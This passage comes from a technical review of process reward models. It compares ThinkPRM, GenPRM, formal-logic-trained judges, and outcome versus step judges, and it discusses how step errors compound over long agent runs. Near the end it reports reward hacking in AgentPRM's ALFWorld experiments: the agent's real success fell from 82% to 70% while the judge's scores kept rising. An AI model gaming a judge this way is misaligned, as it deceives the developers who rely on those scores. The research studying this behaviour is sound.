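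Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues average over both orders. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests 14 models on 502 choices from long research and engineering tasks, gives credit only when a model chooses correctly in both.

TASTE also provides limited evidence that written instructions help. In one comparison, giving five models the researchers' scoring rubric raised all of their scores, by between 1 and 15 points. Examples of researchers' preferences were less reliable, helping GPT-5.6 Sol but hurting Claude Opus 5. The explanations suggest that the models often used these examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

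The models didn't always follow the rubric, which warned against focusing on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on this 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt worked better than the rubric's warning, raising the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

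## Judges fine-tuned to write out their reasoning

A prompted judge can apply a new definition of a good step given in its instructions, but smaller models often fail to return a usable verdict. A step classifier always returns a score, but its training labels fix what the score means. Developers of reasoning judges hope to combine these advantages. Fine-tuning teaches the model to check every step and give its verdict in a fixed form, while writing out the check lets it use knowledge of physics or programming it learned before fine-tuning. If this works, a judge fine-tuned only on mathematics should lose less performance than a classifier when the task changes.

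### Training on 1,000 written checks

ThinkPRM, the reasoning judge built by Khalifa and colleagues, is the main test of this idea. To create its training data, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote up to four checks of each whole or partial solution from PRM800K. A check was kept only if it matched the human labels, gave a readable verdict on every step and stayed within 4,096 tokens (word fragments). The 1,000 checks kept for training contain 8,099 step verdicts. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on them took an hour and a half on one GPU.

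After ThinkPRM writes its check, the researchers append the question "Is the solution correct?" and use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to compute a single score for the solution so far. When it chooses among finished solutions, ThinkPRM therefore works much like an ORM that has learned to check steps. Its scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so a vote weighted by them is close to a count of the solutions it approves.

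The filter matters more than the number of checks. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a looser filter that required only the verdict on the whole solution to be right. It kept 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 for the strict filter, but produced a clearly worse judge. The step labels don't have to come from people, since 1,000 checks filtered with Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels worked about as well. Labelling on this scale is feasible for agent tasks, since AgentProcessBench already has about as many labelled steps.

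The table compares each base model before and after fine-tuning, using Olympiad-level solutions from ProcessBench. F1 here measures the yes-or-no verdict on each solution, for which guessing scores 39.1, so it isn't comparable with the F1 for locating the first error.

| Base model | F1, prompted | F1, fine-tuned | Unusable outputs, prompted | Unusable outputs, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
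| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model could probably already check many of these solutions but couldn't turn its checks into verdicts, since a thousand examples are unlikely to teach it enough mathematics to explain a 71-point gain. The prompt also accounts for part of the benefit attributed to fine-tuning. When Khalifa and colleagues told the prompted 14B model to look for the first wrong step before giving its verdict, its F1 rose from 72.8 to 77.7, which cuts the benefit of fine-tuning from 14.5 points to 9.6. Even with that instruction, 17% of its outputs were unusable, so formatting may also explain much of the remaining gap.

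After ThinkPRM marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong even when they are right. The instructions for writing its training checks were to stop at the first wrong step, so the training data contained few verdicts on later steps. This weakness could matter for agents because, when an agent recovers from a failed query, the judge may mark the correct steps that follow as wrong.

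### Physics questions and short programs

Khalifa and colleagues tested ThinkPRM-14B on two tasks outside mathematics. The first used 86 PhD-level physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science benchmark, with up to 32 solutions per question written by Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The second used 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with programs written by Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B. ThinkPRM beat a step classifier trained on all of PRM800K by 8 points in physics and 4.5 points in programming.

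Both judges started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and chose among the same solutions by weighted voting. But the classifier was trained on almost 90 times as many step labels as ThinkPRM. It also used far less computation per solution, because it gave its verdicts without generating any text first.

The margins amount to about seven physics questions and nine programs. If only one of the two judges chose correctly on 15 of the physics questions and 25 of the programs, both margins would be slightly under two standard errors. The classifier's physics accuracy also dropped sharply at 32 solutions, so the physics gap may be smaller with fewer solutions.

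The scoring rule may have put the classifier at a further disadvantage. Khalifa and colleagues rated each solution by the classifier's score for the last step, but Zhang and colleagues found that classifiers trained on human labels select solutions better with the product or the minimum of their step scores. Recomputing the results with those rules would require no new training.

Within mathematics, ThinkPRM beat the classifier by up to 8 points of F1 with about 1% of the labels, which shows its data efficiency. The physics and programming results bear on transfer, but they don't separate the effect of writing out a check from the effect of having seen much less mathematics. Testing whether the mathematical fine-tuning itself transfers requires comparing ThinkPRM with the same model merely prompted. Khalifa and colleagues include that prompted model among their baselines, but the margins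 they state outside mathematics are over the classifier.

They also report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a classifier trained on many labels, struggled on LiveCodeBench, and conclude that classifiers are fragile when the domain changes. However, Chen and colleagues' mathematical classifier gained up to 7 points over majority voting on the same benchmark. That classifier had 72 billion parameters, so a larger base model may compensate for the lack of written reasoning.

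The extra computation seems worthwhile in physics. Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with majority voting at equal total compute, which let voting use many more solutions. The two did about equally well on small compute budgets, and ThinkPRM did better on larger ones.

Both tasks are still close to mathematics. On data analysis, ThinkPRM did worse than majority voting, as did GenPRM, the other well-known reasoning judge.

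### Checking a step by running code

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained GenPRM on mathematics alone. For each step, the judge writes an analysis and then a short Python program to test the step. A separate system runs the program and adds the output to the judge's text before the judge gives its verdict. For example, if a step claims that 2(3x − 7) equals 6x − 7, the program can expand the brackets and show that the claim is false.

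The training labels combine two sources. Zhao and colleagues first estimate the chance of success before and after each step from 32 to 128 continuations, and take the ratio:

$$P_t = \frac{\text{chance of success after step } t}{\text{chance of success before step } t}$$

A step counts as correct if the chance of reaching the right answer after it is at least 0.8 times the chance before it. A step that lowers the chance from 0.50 to 0.45 passes, while one that lowers it to 0.30 fails, although both would usually be marked correct under hard Monte Carlo labelling. QwQ-32B, a later model than the one that wrote ThinkPRM's checks, then writes the analyses and programs and labels each step itself. The researchers discarded every solution in which the two sets of labels disagreed on any step, about 51% of the total, which left 23,000 examples.

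They also tested what each part of the check contributes. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter judge's average F1 for finding first errors on ProcessBench.

| Trained to write | Used when judging | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Verdicts only | 60.0 |
| Code | Code, not run | 64.2 |
| Code | Code, run | 69.6 |
| Analysis | Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code | Both, code not run | 79.9 |
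| Analysis and code | Both, code run | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the written analysis. Running the code adds 5.4 points for a judge that writes only code, but only 0.6 for one that also writes an analysis. The scores in the table somewhat overstate the value of writing, because those for judges that write a check come from a vote over eight checks. With a single check, the full judge scores 75.2.

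QwQ-32B, the model that wrote the training checks, scored higher as a judge than the model fine-tuned on them. When Zhao and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B without fine-tuning it, it scored 83.7, compared with 77.6 for GenPRM-32B with one check and 82.6 with eight. Fine-tuning is more useful for giving a small model some of a larger model's skill at judging.

Outside mathematics, a judge can check a step by running code only if the step makes a claim that a program can test and the judge has access to the facts needed to test it. In algebra, the text contains both. A program could also check a physics calculation, but it would need to look up the cofactor for breaking down fatty acids to catch the false statement that it is biotin. In the invented office task, the judge would need the company's database to find that a total mixes euros and dollars, and no calculation would show that copying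 in an outside mailing list breaks company policy. The judge also needs a safe place to run its code.

DataPRM meets these conditions for data analysis, whereas GenPRM could not access the agent's files in that comparison. Zhao and colleagues leave GenPRM's use in programming and general reasoning to future work.

### Learning from formal logic

Writing out its checks can make a judge less dependent on its training subject, and so can training on reasoning that has no subject, such as formal logic. A program can also label every step of formal logic exactly. The judges in this part are step classifiers that write no reasoning, but their results help show what transfers when the labels are accurate.

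Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, trained a judge called FoVer this way. Language models wrote logical deductions and formal proofs of the answers to grade-school word problems, and two verification programs, Z3 and Isabelle, labelled 40,000 steps. To check a deduction, Z3 looks for a case in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. Suppose the problem states A → B, B → C and A. A solution first derives B, then concludes C from B and A → B. For the second step, the program tests

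$$B \land (A \to B) \land \lnot C$$

At least one case satisfies this formula, so the step is wrong. C follows from the problem, but not from the premises the step cites.

Kamoi and colleagues then tested FoVer and several mathematical judges on tasks unlike their training data, having them pick one of seven solutions. The first column averages two tests of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU-Pro-NoMath has questions from many subjects, with the mathematical ones removed. The three puzzle tasks involve schedules, shuffled objects and word sorting. The last column is the mean over all six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

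| Judge | Language inference | MMLU-Pro-NoMath | Puzzles | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 47.8 | 56.8 | 74.0 | 62.4 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data (mathematics) | 52.2 | 56.8 | 74.0 | 63.9 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data (mathematics) | 50.8 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 65.1 |
| FoVer, from Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 54.8 | 80.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 58.4 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.1 | 62.7 |
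| Skywork-PRM (mathematics and code) | 55.2 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 56.8 | 60.4 | 69.3 | 63.7 |
| FoVer, from Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 60.4 | 70.7 | 64.9 |

The gain of 5.3 points with Llama is about 79 of 1,500 questions, which is too many to be due to chance. The gain with Qwen is 13 questions, roughly one standard error if the choice of judge affects the result on a tenth of the 1,500. Kamoi and colleagues also tried a newer base model, Qwen3-4B, on five benchmarks, and the average rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. Training on logic may mainly help models that were already weak judges.

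FoVer can also be too strict. In one solution, an intermediate step harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44. FoVer scored the step 0.68, while the untrained model scored it 1.00. This is a label shift, because a formal proof does not allow even harmless rounding.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, control the errors more closely. They start from a correct symbolic deduction, corrupt one step, verify that the corrupted step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and recompute the rest as though that step were true. A language model then turns both versions into ordinary prose. The judge receives pairs that match up to a known first error and differ from there on.

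Their judge, built on Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on these examples, with no mathematical solutions. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 4.1 before training, 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The final score is low, but the two RLHFlow judges, built on the same base model and trained on more than 250,000 mathematical examples each, score only 28.4 and 26.6 in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

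Llama's score of 4.1 before training probably understates what it can do. Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a judge scores a correct ProcessBench step above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Llama reached 67.4% before training and 77.3% after training on formal steps. The model could already tell many good steps from bad ones, and training on logic improved this ability as well as the form of its answers.

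A rise in F1 can also come from a change in strictness. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports on a version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B trained with problems in PDDL, a formal language for planning tasks. In biology, its F1 rose from 22.8 to 29.6. The share of errors it found rose from 13.2% to 18.4%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 86.1% to 75.7%. Changing the original judge's threshold so that it approved less often might have had a similar effect. In physics, the new version also found more errors and accepted fewer correct solutions, but F1 barely changed, from 36.4 to 36.2.

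Little theory predicts when such training will transfer. *VeriBound* (2026) notes that no existing bound relates a judge's accuracy on formally verified steps to its error on tasks that no program can verify.

### Does the training narrow the judge?

A lower score outside mathematics isn't enough to show that training has made a judge specialize in mathematics. *GPRM* reports that, on the PPE benchmark, its 4-billion-parameter judge scores 0.71 in mathematics and 0.58 on GPQA's science questions. Athene-RM-70B, a much larger reward model, drops further, from 0.79 to 0.59.

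A better test compares a judge with its own untrained base model on the new task. In Kamoi and colleagues' results, all three existing Qwen judges score 0.3 to 1.3 points below untrained Qwen 2.5 7B. This may reflect narrowing, but the differences are small, and at least two of the judges have Qwen2.5-Math in their names. That base model was already specialised in mathematics, so any loss could come from that earlier specialisation. The two mathematical judges built on Llama scored above their base.

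Chi and Wang tested what appear to be some of the same judges on seven logic and general reasoning benchmarks and found no narrowing. Their two mathematical Qwen judges averaged 61.0% and 60.1%, compared with 56.7% for the untrained model. But the two studies' results differ too much on individual benchmarks to be pooled: with untrained Llama as the judge, accuracy at tracking shuffled objects is 90.0% in one study and 39.1% in the other.

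Khalifa and colleagues found more direct evidence of narrowing when they trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 mathematical checks instead of 1,000. The model became better at choosing mathematical solutions but somewhat worse outside mathematics. They attribute the loss to the difference between the training data and the new tasks. Both versions write out their reasoning, so writing it out doesn't by itself protect a judge from narrowing. Supervised training also lowered tool-call judges' scores on benchmarks they hadn't trained on, including the scores of the judge that explained its choices. In Lee and colleagues' tests, step judges that write out their reasoning trailed other designs on many subjects.

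The classifier may therefore have trailed ThinkPRM in physics and programming because it trained on far more mathematics, rather than because it wrote no reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues also trained classifiers on as few as 1,000 solutions, but used them to study data efficiency in mathematics. Testing one of these on the physics and programming tasks, alongside the prompted base model and both versions of ThinkPRM, would help separate the effect of writing out reasoning from that of the amount of training.

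## How step errors add up over long trajectories

A judge moved from algebra to agent work could keep the same accuracy on each step and still do much worse on whole runs, because an agent's run has more steps and each one is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

### False alarms in a flawless run

If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps, independently of one another, and a run fails when any step is flagged, a flawless run of T steps passes with probability 0.95^T. Applying a fixed threshold to a run's lowest step score works the same way. The table shows this probability and how often a run with one wrong step passes if the judge catches 60% of wrong steps.

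| Steps | Passes a flawless run | Passes a run with one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 16 | 44% | 19% |
| 40 | 13% | 5% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A grade-school solution in ProcessBench typically has five steps. Failed τ²-Bench runs average about 16 steps in Fan and colleagues' data, which count only the agent's own messages. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 120 steps for failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long coding tasks. It also counts 29 steps for failed τ²-Bench runs, using a different method from Fan and colleagues, so step counts from different studies aren't directly comparable.

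At 40 steps, the judge fails 87% of flawless runs and 95% of flawed ones, so a failing verdict does little to tell the two apart. A pass is as informative as it is for shorter runs, because a flawless run is 2.4 times as likely to pass as a flawed one at any length, but few runs pass. To pass 77% of flawless 40-step runs, the judge would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of good steps to about 0.6%.

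False alarms are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose the judge flags 1% of good steps in half of all runs and 9% in the other half, perhaps because it misjudges calls to a tool that only some runs use. The average is still 5%, but the judge passes 35% of flawless 40-step runs, compared with 13% if the rate were 5% in every run. At the extreme, a judge that flags every step in 5% of runs and no steps in the rest passes 95% of flawless runs of any length. For a given average, such variation always raises the pass rate because it concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs.

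If a judge scores all the candidates too high or too low by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compare unfinished coding runs on the same task. Candidates of different lengths are harder to rank fairly. The judge in the table would pass a flawless 10-step run 60% of the time and a flawless 40-step run 13% of the time, so it would tend to favour agents that stop early.

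### Replacing the minimum

Averaging the step scores greatly reduces the effect of a single false alarm, but it also makes real mistakes harder to detect. Suppose the judge scores each step 0 or 1, has the same 5% false-alarm rate, and always catches a wrong step. In a five-step run, one wrong step lowers the expected mean by 0.19, about two standard deviations of the mean for a flawless run. In a 40-step run, it lowers the expected mean by 0.024, or 0.7 standard deviations, even if that step deleted the customer's files.

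The product of step scores falls as a solution gets longer, even when the judge flags no errors. Forty sound steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.13. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how this affects selection in mathematics. Each test took 32 candidate solutions to a problem, copied one with a step deleted, and replaced another candidate with the copy. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, which can raise the product even if the argument gets worse. Averaged over seven judges and two benchmarks, selection by the product changed 9.6 percentage points more often than selection by the geometric mean (the T-th root of the product for T steps) and 10.1 points more often than selection by the minimum.

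More stable choices didn't lead to more right answers. With a Qwen judge and unedited solutions, the product and the geometric mean each picked 447 right answers out of 500 on grade-school problems. On harder problems, the product picked 372 right answers and the geometric mean picked 369.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean of the step scores worked slightly better than the minimum in mathematics, but kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. That reason is weaker for agents, which can often repair a mistake.

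### Four judges from one base model

If adding up step scores is the problem, a judge that gives one score to the whole solution should handle long solutions better. Lee and colleagues tested this by building four judges from the same base model: an outcome classifier, a step classifier and a reasoning version of each. They trained the reasoning outcome judge on written checks whose final verdict matched the known result, and the reasoning step judge on written checks that matched every step label up to the first error.

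In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, the results agreed with earlier work. Step classifiers chose better solutions than outcome classifiers, and the smallest outcome classifier did worse than majority voting. Both reasoning judges beat the classifiers, and the outcome judge did slightly better than the step judge.

For the test on 14 subjects, Lee and colleagues trained the judges on the automatically labelled solutions used to train VersaPRM. The table shows the percentage of about 2,000 questions answered correctly when each judge picks one of 16 solutions per question. The base model has 14 billion parameters. The last row is calculated from the published scores.

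| Policy model | Majority voting | Outcome classifier | Step classifier | Reasoning outcome judge | Reasoning step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| gemma-2-9b | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
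| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The step classifier no longer outperforms the outcome classifier. The reasoning outcome judge scores highest with every policy model, 2.0 to 5.0 points above the next best. Lee and colleagues found much the same pattern with two other base models, and the reasoning outcome judge also led on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. On medical and legal exams, it beat the reasoning step judge with one policy model and roughly tied with it with the other.

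Lee and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step judge isn't competitive, which is true when there are few solutions to choose from. With four per question, it averages 60.9%, compared with 62.1% for the step classifier and 62.5% for the outcome classifier. With 16, it matches both classifiers on average and beats them on solutions by gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-70B. It clearly trails only the reasoning outcome judge.

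The choice of aggregation rule doesn't explain these results. The step classifier's scores above use the minimum, which did 0.3 to 2.5 points better than the mean and about as well as the product.

The two reasoning judges also differ in training data and speed. The outcome judge was trained on 171,780 checks and the step judge on 94,156. The outcome judge takes nearly twice as long per solution (0.057 seconds compared with 0.031) because the step judge stops at the first error it finds. Both go through the solution step by step, since the outcome judge's prompt asks for that too, but the outcome judge can find a mistake, continue, and still approve the solution.

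### What the theorems assume

Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that step judges get worse with length. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is right, given that all the earlier steps are. The probability f that the whole solution is right is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log u_t$$

A step classifier replaces each u_t with an estimate û_t. If it multiplies the estimates, the errors in their logarithms add up to a total error

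$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t\big)$$

Each error has a systematic part and a random part. The theorem assumes that the random part has an average variance of at least σ² per step. It also assumes that random errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and that errors within k steps of each other have a covariance no lower than −ρ, which limits how far they can cancel out. If σ² is greater than 2kρ, then

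$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

so the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to length. With invented values of σ² = 0.01, k = 1 and ρ = 0.002, the bound is 0.03 for five steps and 0.24 for 40. Taking square roots and undoing the logarithm, the overall score would typically be off by a factor of at least 1.2 in the short solution and 1.6 in the long one.

For a reasoning step judge, sampling the written check adds a variance of at least τ² per step, which makes the bound (σ² + τ² − 2kρ)T. Averaging several checks doesn't necessarily remove the growth with T, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, and under one more assumption this gap also grows with T.

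For an outcome judge, let ε be the error in the logarithm of its single score. If v is an upper limit on the variance of its random part and b² is the average square of its systematic part, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] \le v + b^2$$

This bound doesn't depend on length, but only because Lee and colleagues assume that v doesn't. An outcome judge that was less reliable on long solutions would violate this assumption, so the comparison between the two kinds of judge depends on an assumption that needs to be tested experimentally.

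The theorems also don't closely match the experiments. They assume that step scores are multiplied, whereas Lee and colleagues' step classifier uses the minimum and their reasoning step judge gives a final yes or no. A large error in a score needn't lead to a wrong choice, since errors shared by the candidates cancel when they are ranked. Systematic errors in the same direction would make the squared error grow with T², even though clustered false alarms raised the pass rate in the earlier calculation.

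Finally, the theorems assume that if the final step is right, every earlier step was right too, which rules out recovering from an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* makes a similar assumption in its labels, which mark the whole solution so far as right or wrong. After the first error, the solution stays marked wrong however it continues.

### Solutions that survive a wrong step

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails, using the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer (about 520 solutions, or 15.3% of the benchmark). Step judges were particularly poor at recognising that the answers were right. Outcome judges did better, and they improved with a larger base model, while step judges got worse with one.

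Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that step judges miss recoveries. But every solution in this test has a right answer, so a judge that approved everything would get a perfect score. ProcessBench also labels only the first error, so we don't know how many of the solutions later corrected the mistake. In the others, two errors may have cancelled out, or the faulty step may not have affected the answer. A step judge that rejects such a solution may be working as its developers intended.

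The outcome judges' success is also hard to interpret because, in mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained them to approve a solution only if all its steps were right. By that standard they should have rejected these solutions, so they may have detected the errors and approved the solutions anyway, or they may have failed to detect them.

The outcome judges' scores depended on the earlier steps as well as the final answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced everything before the final step with steps from other solutions, the scores fell sharply, and more so for the larger model.

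### Length, noise and missing examples

Lee and colleagues sorted the solutions from the 14 subjects into eight groups by length. Solutions in the shortest group had one or two steps, and those in the longest had 14 to 162. The step judges fell further behind the outcome judges as solutions got longer. Since all four judges saw the same solutions, this is the most direct evidence that length hurts step judges more than outcome judges.

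A second analysis correlates the average length of a subject's solutions with each judge's gain over majority voting. The correlation is −0.61 for the reasoning step judge, −0.06 for the step classifier, 0.32 for the outcome classifier and 0.40 for the reasoning outcome judge. With only 14 subjects, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the reasoning step judge's correlation is significant. The step classifier, to which the first theorem applies most directly, shows almost no correlation. Subjects with long solutions also differ in other ways, such as how much calculation they need.

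Step judges also depend on step labels, which are less reliable outside mathematics, while outcome labels need only an answer key. To test the effect of bad labels, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's step labels and retrained the judges. The step classifier became much worse at recognising correct solutions to grade-school problems, while the reasoning step judge was fairly robust.

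Label noise could explain why the step classifier loses its advantage outside mathematics. But when Lee and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, relabel the steps for the 14 subjects, the step classifier's accuracy with 16 solutions rose by only 1.0 point and the reasoning step judge's by 0.6. Either label noise wasn't the main problem, or the new labels weren't much better than the old ones.

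For the reasoning step judge, they suggest a different cause, the filter on its training checks. The filter keeps a check only if it matches the label on every step, so, as with false alarms, the chance of a mismatch grows with the number of steps. If a check matched each label 95% of the time, the filter would keep 77% of checks on flawless five-step solutions and 13% on flawless 40-step ones. In the real data, it kept 28.0% of all checks and 13.5% of those in engineering, while the outcome judge's filter kept 51.1%.

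As a result, the judge trained mostly on short solutions and then had to assess long ones. Lee and colleagues measure this mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average number of steps one would have to add to or remove from each training solution to match the lengths in the test set. The distance rises from 0.2 before filtering to 0.5 after the outcome filter and 3.1 after the step filter. In mathematics, filtering happened to reduce it from 2.8 to 1.6. Across the 14 subjects, the reasoning step judge gained less where the mismatch was larger, with a correlation of −0.63.

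Correcting part of the mismatch hardly helped. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the checks and reduced the distance from 3.1 to 2.0, but raised accuracy with 16 solutions only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The reasoning outcome judge scored 70.0% on the same solutions. The lack of long examples probably explains only part of the gap, although the looser filter also admits checks with wrong step verdicts, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

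### From written solutions to agent runs

Lee and colleagues studied written answers to exam questions. They fine-tuned all four judges to imitate examples, so the results don't cover prompted judges or judges trained by reinforcement learning, which did much better than imitation on unfamiliar tool calls. None of the four judges could use tools.

Repaired mistakes are common in agent runs. Qi and colleagues had people mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, an average of 7.6 per run. One error in each run was responsible for the failure. Agents later repaired 61.9% of the others, and another 6.6% remained but did no harm.

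In Fan and colleagues' data, 8.0% of the steps in successful τ²-Bench runs are wrong, or about one per run. If each run is scored by its lowest step score, even a perfect step judge would therefore reject many successful runs.

Prompted judges also have trouble finding the decisive error in a long run. In tests by Qi and colleagues, existing methods identified the right step in 35% to 50% of short runs and under 15% of long ones. *DeFA* (2026), which breaks the search into several model calls, identified it in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130.

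Naming one step out of 100 is harder than naming one out of 10 for any judge, so these declines don't show that step errors are adding up. Accuracy also depends on more than length. Seven prompted models found the decisive step in 41.5% to 52.5% of τ²-Bench runs, but only 20.4% to 34.7% of GAIA runs of about the same length. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between accuracy and length on one set of agent failures, although very long runs in another set were particularly difficult.

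Some of the difficulty comes from fitting a long run into the judge's input. Qi and colleagues' own method gives the judge the current step in full and summarizes other steps more briefly the further away they are. When they truncated the run instead, as they had for the prompted judges, the judge's average accuracy on τ²-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro fell from 38.6% to 17.6%. Outcome judges have to read the same long runs, so there is little reason to expect their errors to stay constant as runs get longer.

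A judge can avoid adding up step scores by rating a run against a fixed list of criteria. Han and colleagues' software judge rates a finished run on each item of its rubric and takes a weighted sum, so a longer run doesn't add more scores that could be wrong. Yao and colleagues apply a similar method to unfinished runs and continue only the most promising ones. With Nemotron 3 Ultra as the agent, this method solved 67.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 63.4% for the best other judge they tested.

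Step judgments are still needed to prevent harmful actions, because an outcome judge that waits until the run ends can't stop them. They can also add information to a verdict on the whole run, as they did on GAIA.

False alarms have a different effect when a judge approves actions one at a time, because each one interrupts the run. A judge that flags 5% of good steps will interrupt a flawless 40-step run twice on average. The run can continue if each interruption only prompts a person or a stronger model to take a second look. If the judge checks only actions that can't be undone, and the run has three of them, the chance of no false alarms is 86%.

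## Training step judges on agent data

Many of the judges that failed on agent tasks had not been trained on the kind of run they were judging. Training them on agent runs could address this, but it requires step labels. A database query has no worked solution to be marked against, and paying people to read forty-step runs is expensive. Developers therefore mostly compute labels from how runs end, or have a stronger model or a planning program assign them.

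### Labels from repeated runs

Choudhury built a judge called AgentPRM for ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent and the judge, both with 3 billion parameters, train in turn over three rounds of four steps each.

1. The agent plays the training games and produces 10,000 runs. A program files each run under every combination of history and action that occurred in it.
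2. For each combination, the program averages the results of the runs filed under it.
3. The judge learns to predict these averages, using the cross-entropy loss from the section on labels with the average in place of a 0 or 1.
4. The agent learns to choose actions that the judge scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its previous version.

The label for taking action a after history s is

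$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{i \in G(s,a)} \gamma^{k_i} R_i$$

where G(s, a) is the set of runs filed under that combination, R_i is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 otherwise, and k_i is the number of actions that followed. The discount γ, usually just below 1, makes slow successes count for less. Suppose four runs of one game open with "go to shelf 1" and three of them succeed ten actions later. With γ = 0.98, the label is 0.75 × 0.98¹⁰, or 0.61.

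This method only has to restart the same game, without returning it to an intermediate state. However, it relies on runs coinciding by chance, which rarely happens after the first few moves. If the 10,000 runs are spread evenly over the 3,257 training games, each game gets about three. Most later steps therefore probably get their label from a single run, so the label shows little more than whether that run succeeded.

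The agent's success rate still rose from 64.9% to 88.1% on 134 test games, and to 91.0% when the judge chose each action from 16 candidates. Most of this gain came from retraining the agent. Before retraining, the agent won only four more games when the judge chose its actions. The test games were new, but they had the same commands and six kinds of chore as the training games, so they don't show how the judge would do in an unfamiliar environment.

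Training against the judge for too long also reduced success, from 82% to 70% in one experiment, while the judge's scores kept rising. This failure is known as reward hacking. Choudhury trained several judges on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose, so comparing them did not reveal the problem.

### Tree search and resets

Tree search produces better-supported labels for later steps by deliberately trying alternatives from the same point. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, grow a tree of possible runs for each task. Their program starts at the first step and repeatedly moves to the next state j with the highest value of

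$$V_j + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N_{\text{parent}}}{1+N_j}}$$

where V is the average result so far, N counts visits and c sets how strongly the search favours little-explored branches. At the end of the branch, the agent proposes several next actions, and the program merges duplicates. The agent then plays on from each new state to the end of the task, several times over. The program averages the results and uses them to update the values of all the earlier steps on that branch. After many repetitions, the values of well-visited states become the training labels.

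To start a new branch, a developer must put the environment in exactly the state it was in at the branching point. They can save a complete copy of the environment, including files, databases and any random seed, or restart the task and replay the recorded actions. Replay works only if the environment responds the same way each time. When Shen and colleagues replayed software runs, about a quarter didn't match the originals.

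Xi and colleagues avoid resets by using the judge's own scores for later steps in place of extra continuations. (Their judge is also called AgentPRM.) If there is no discount, their label for step t of a T-step run works out as

$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^k M_{t+k} + \lambda^{T-t}R$$

where M is the judge's current score for a step, R is the outcome of the run and λ is 0.95. In a six-step shopping run, the outcome makes up 77% of the first step's label. In a 20-step run it makes up only 38%, and the rest comes from the judge's own estimates.

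The judge also learns to match the change in these labels from one step to the next, so it learns both the chance of success ("promise") and the progress made:

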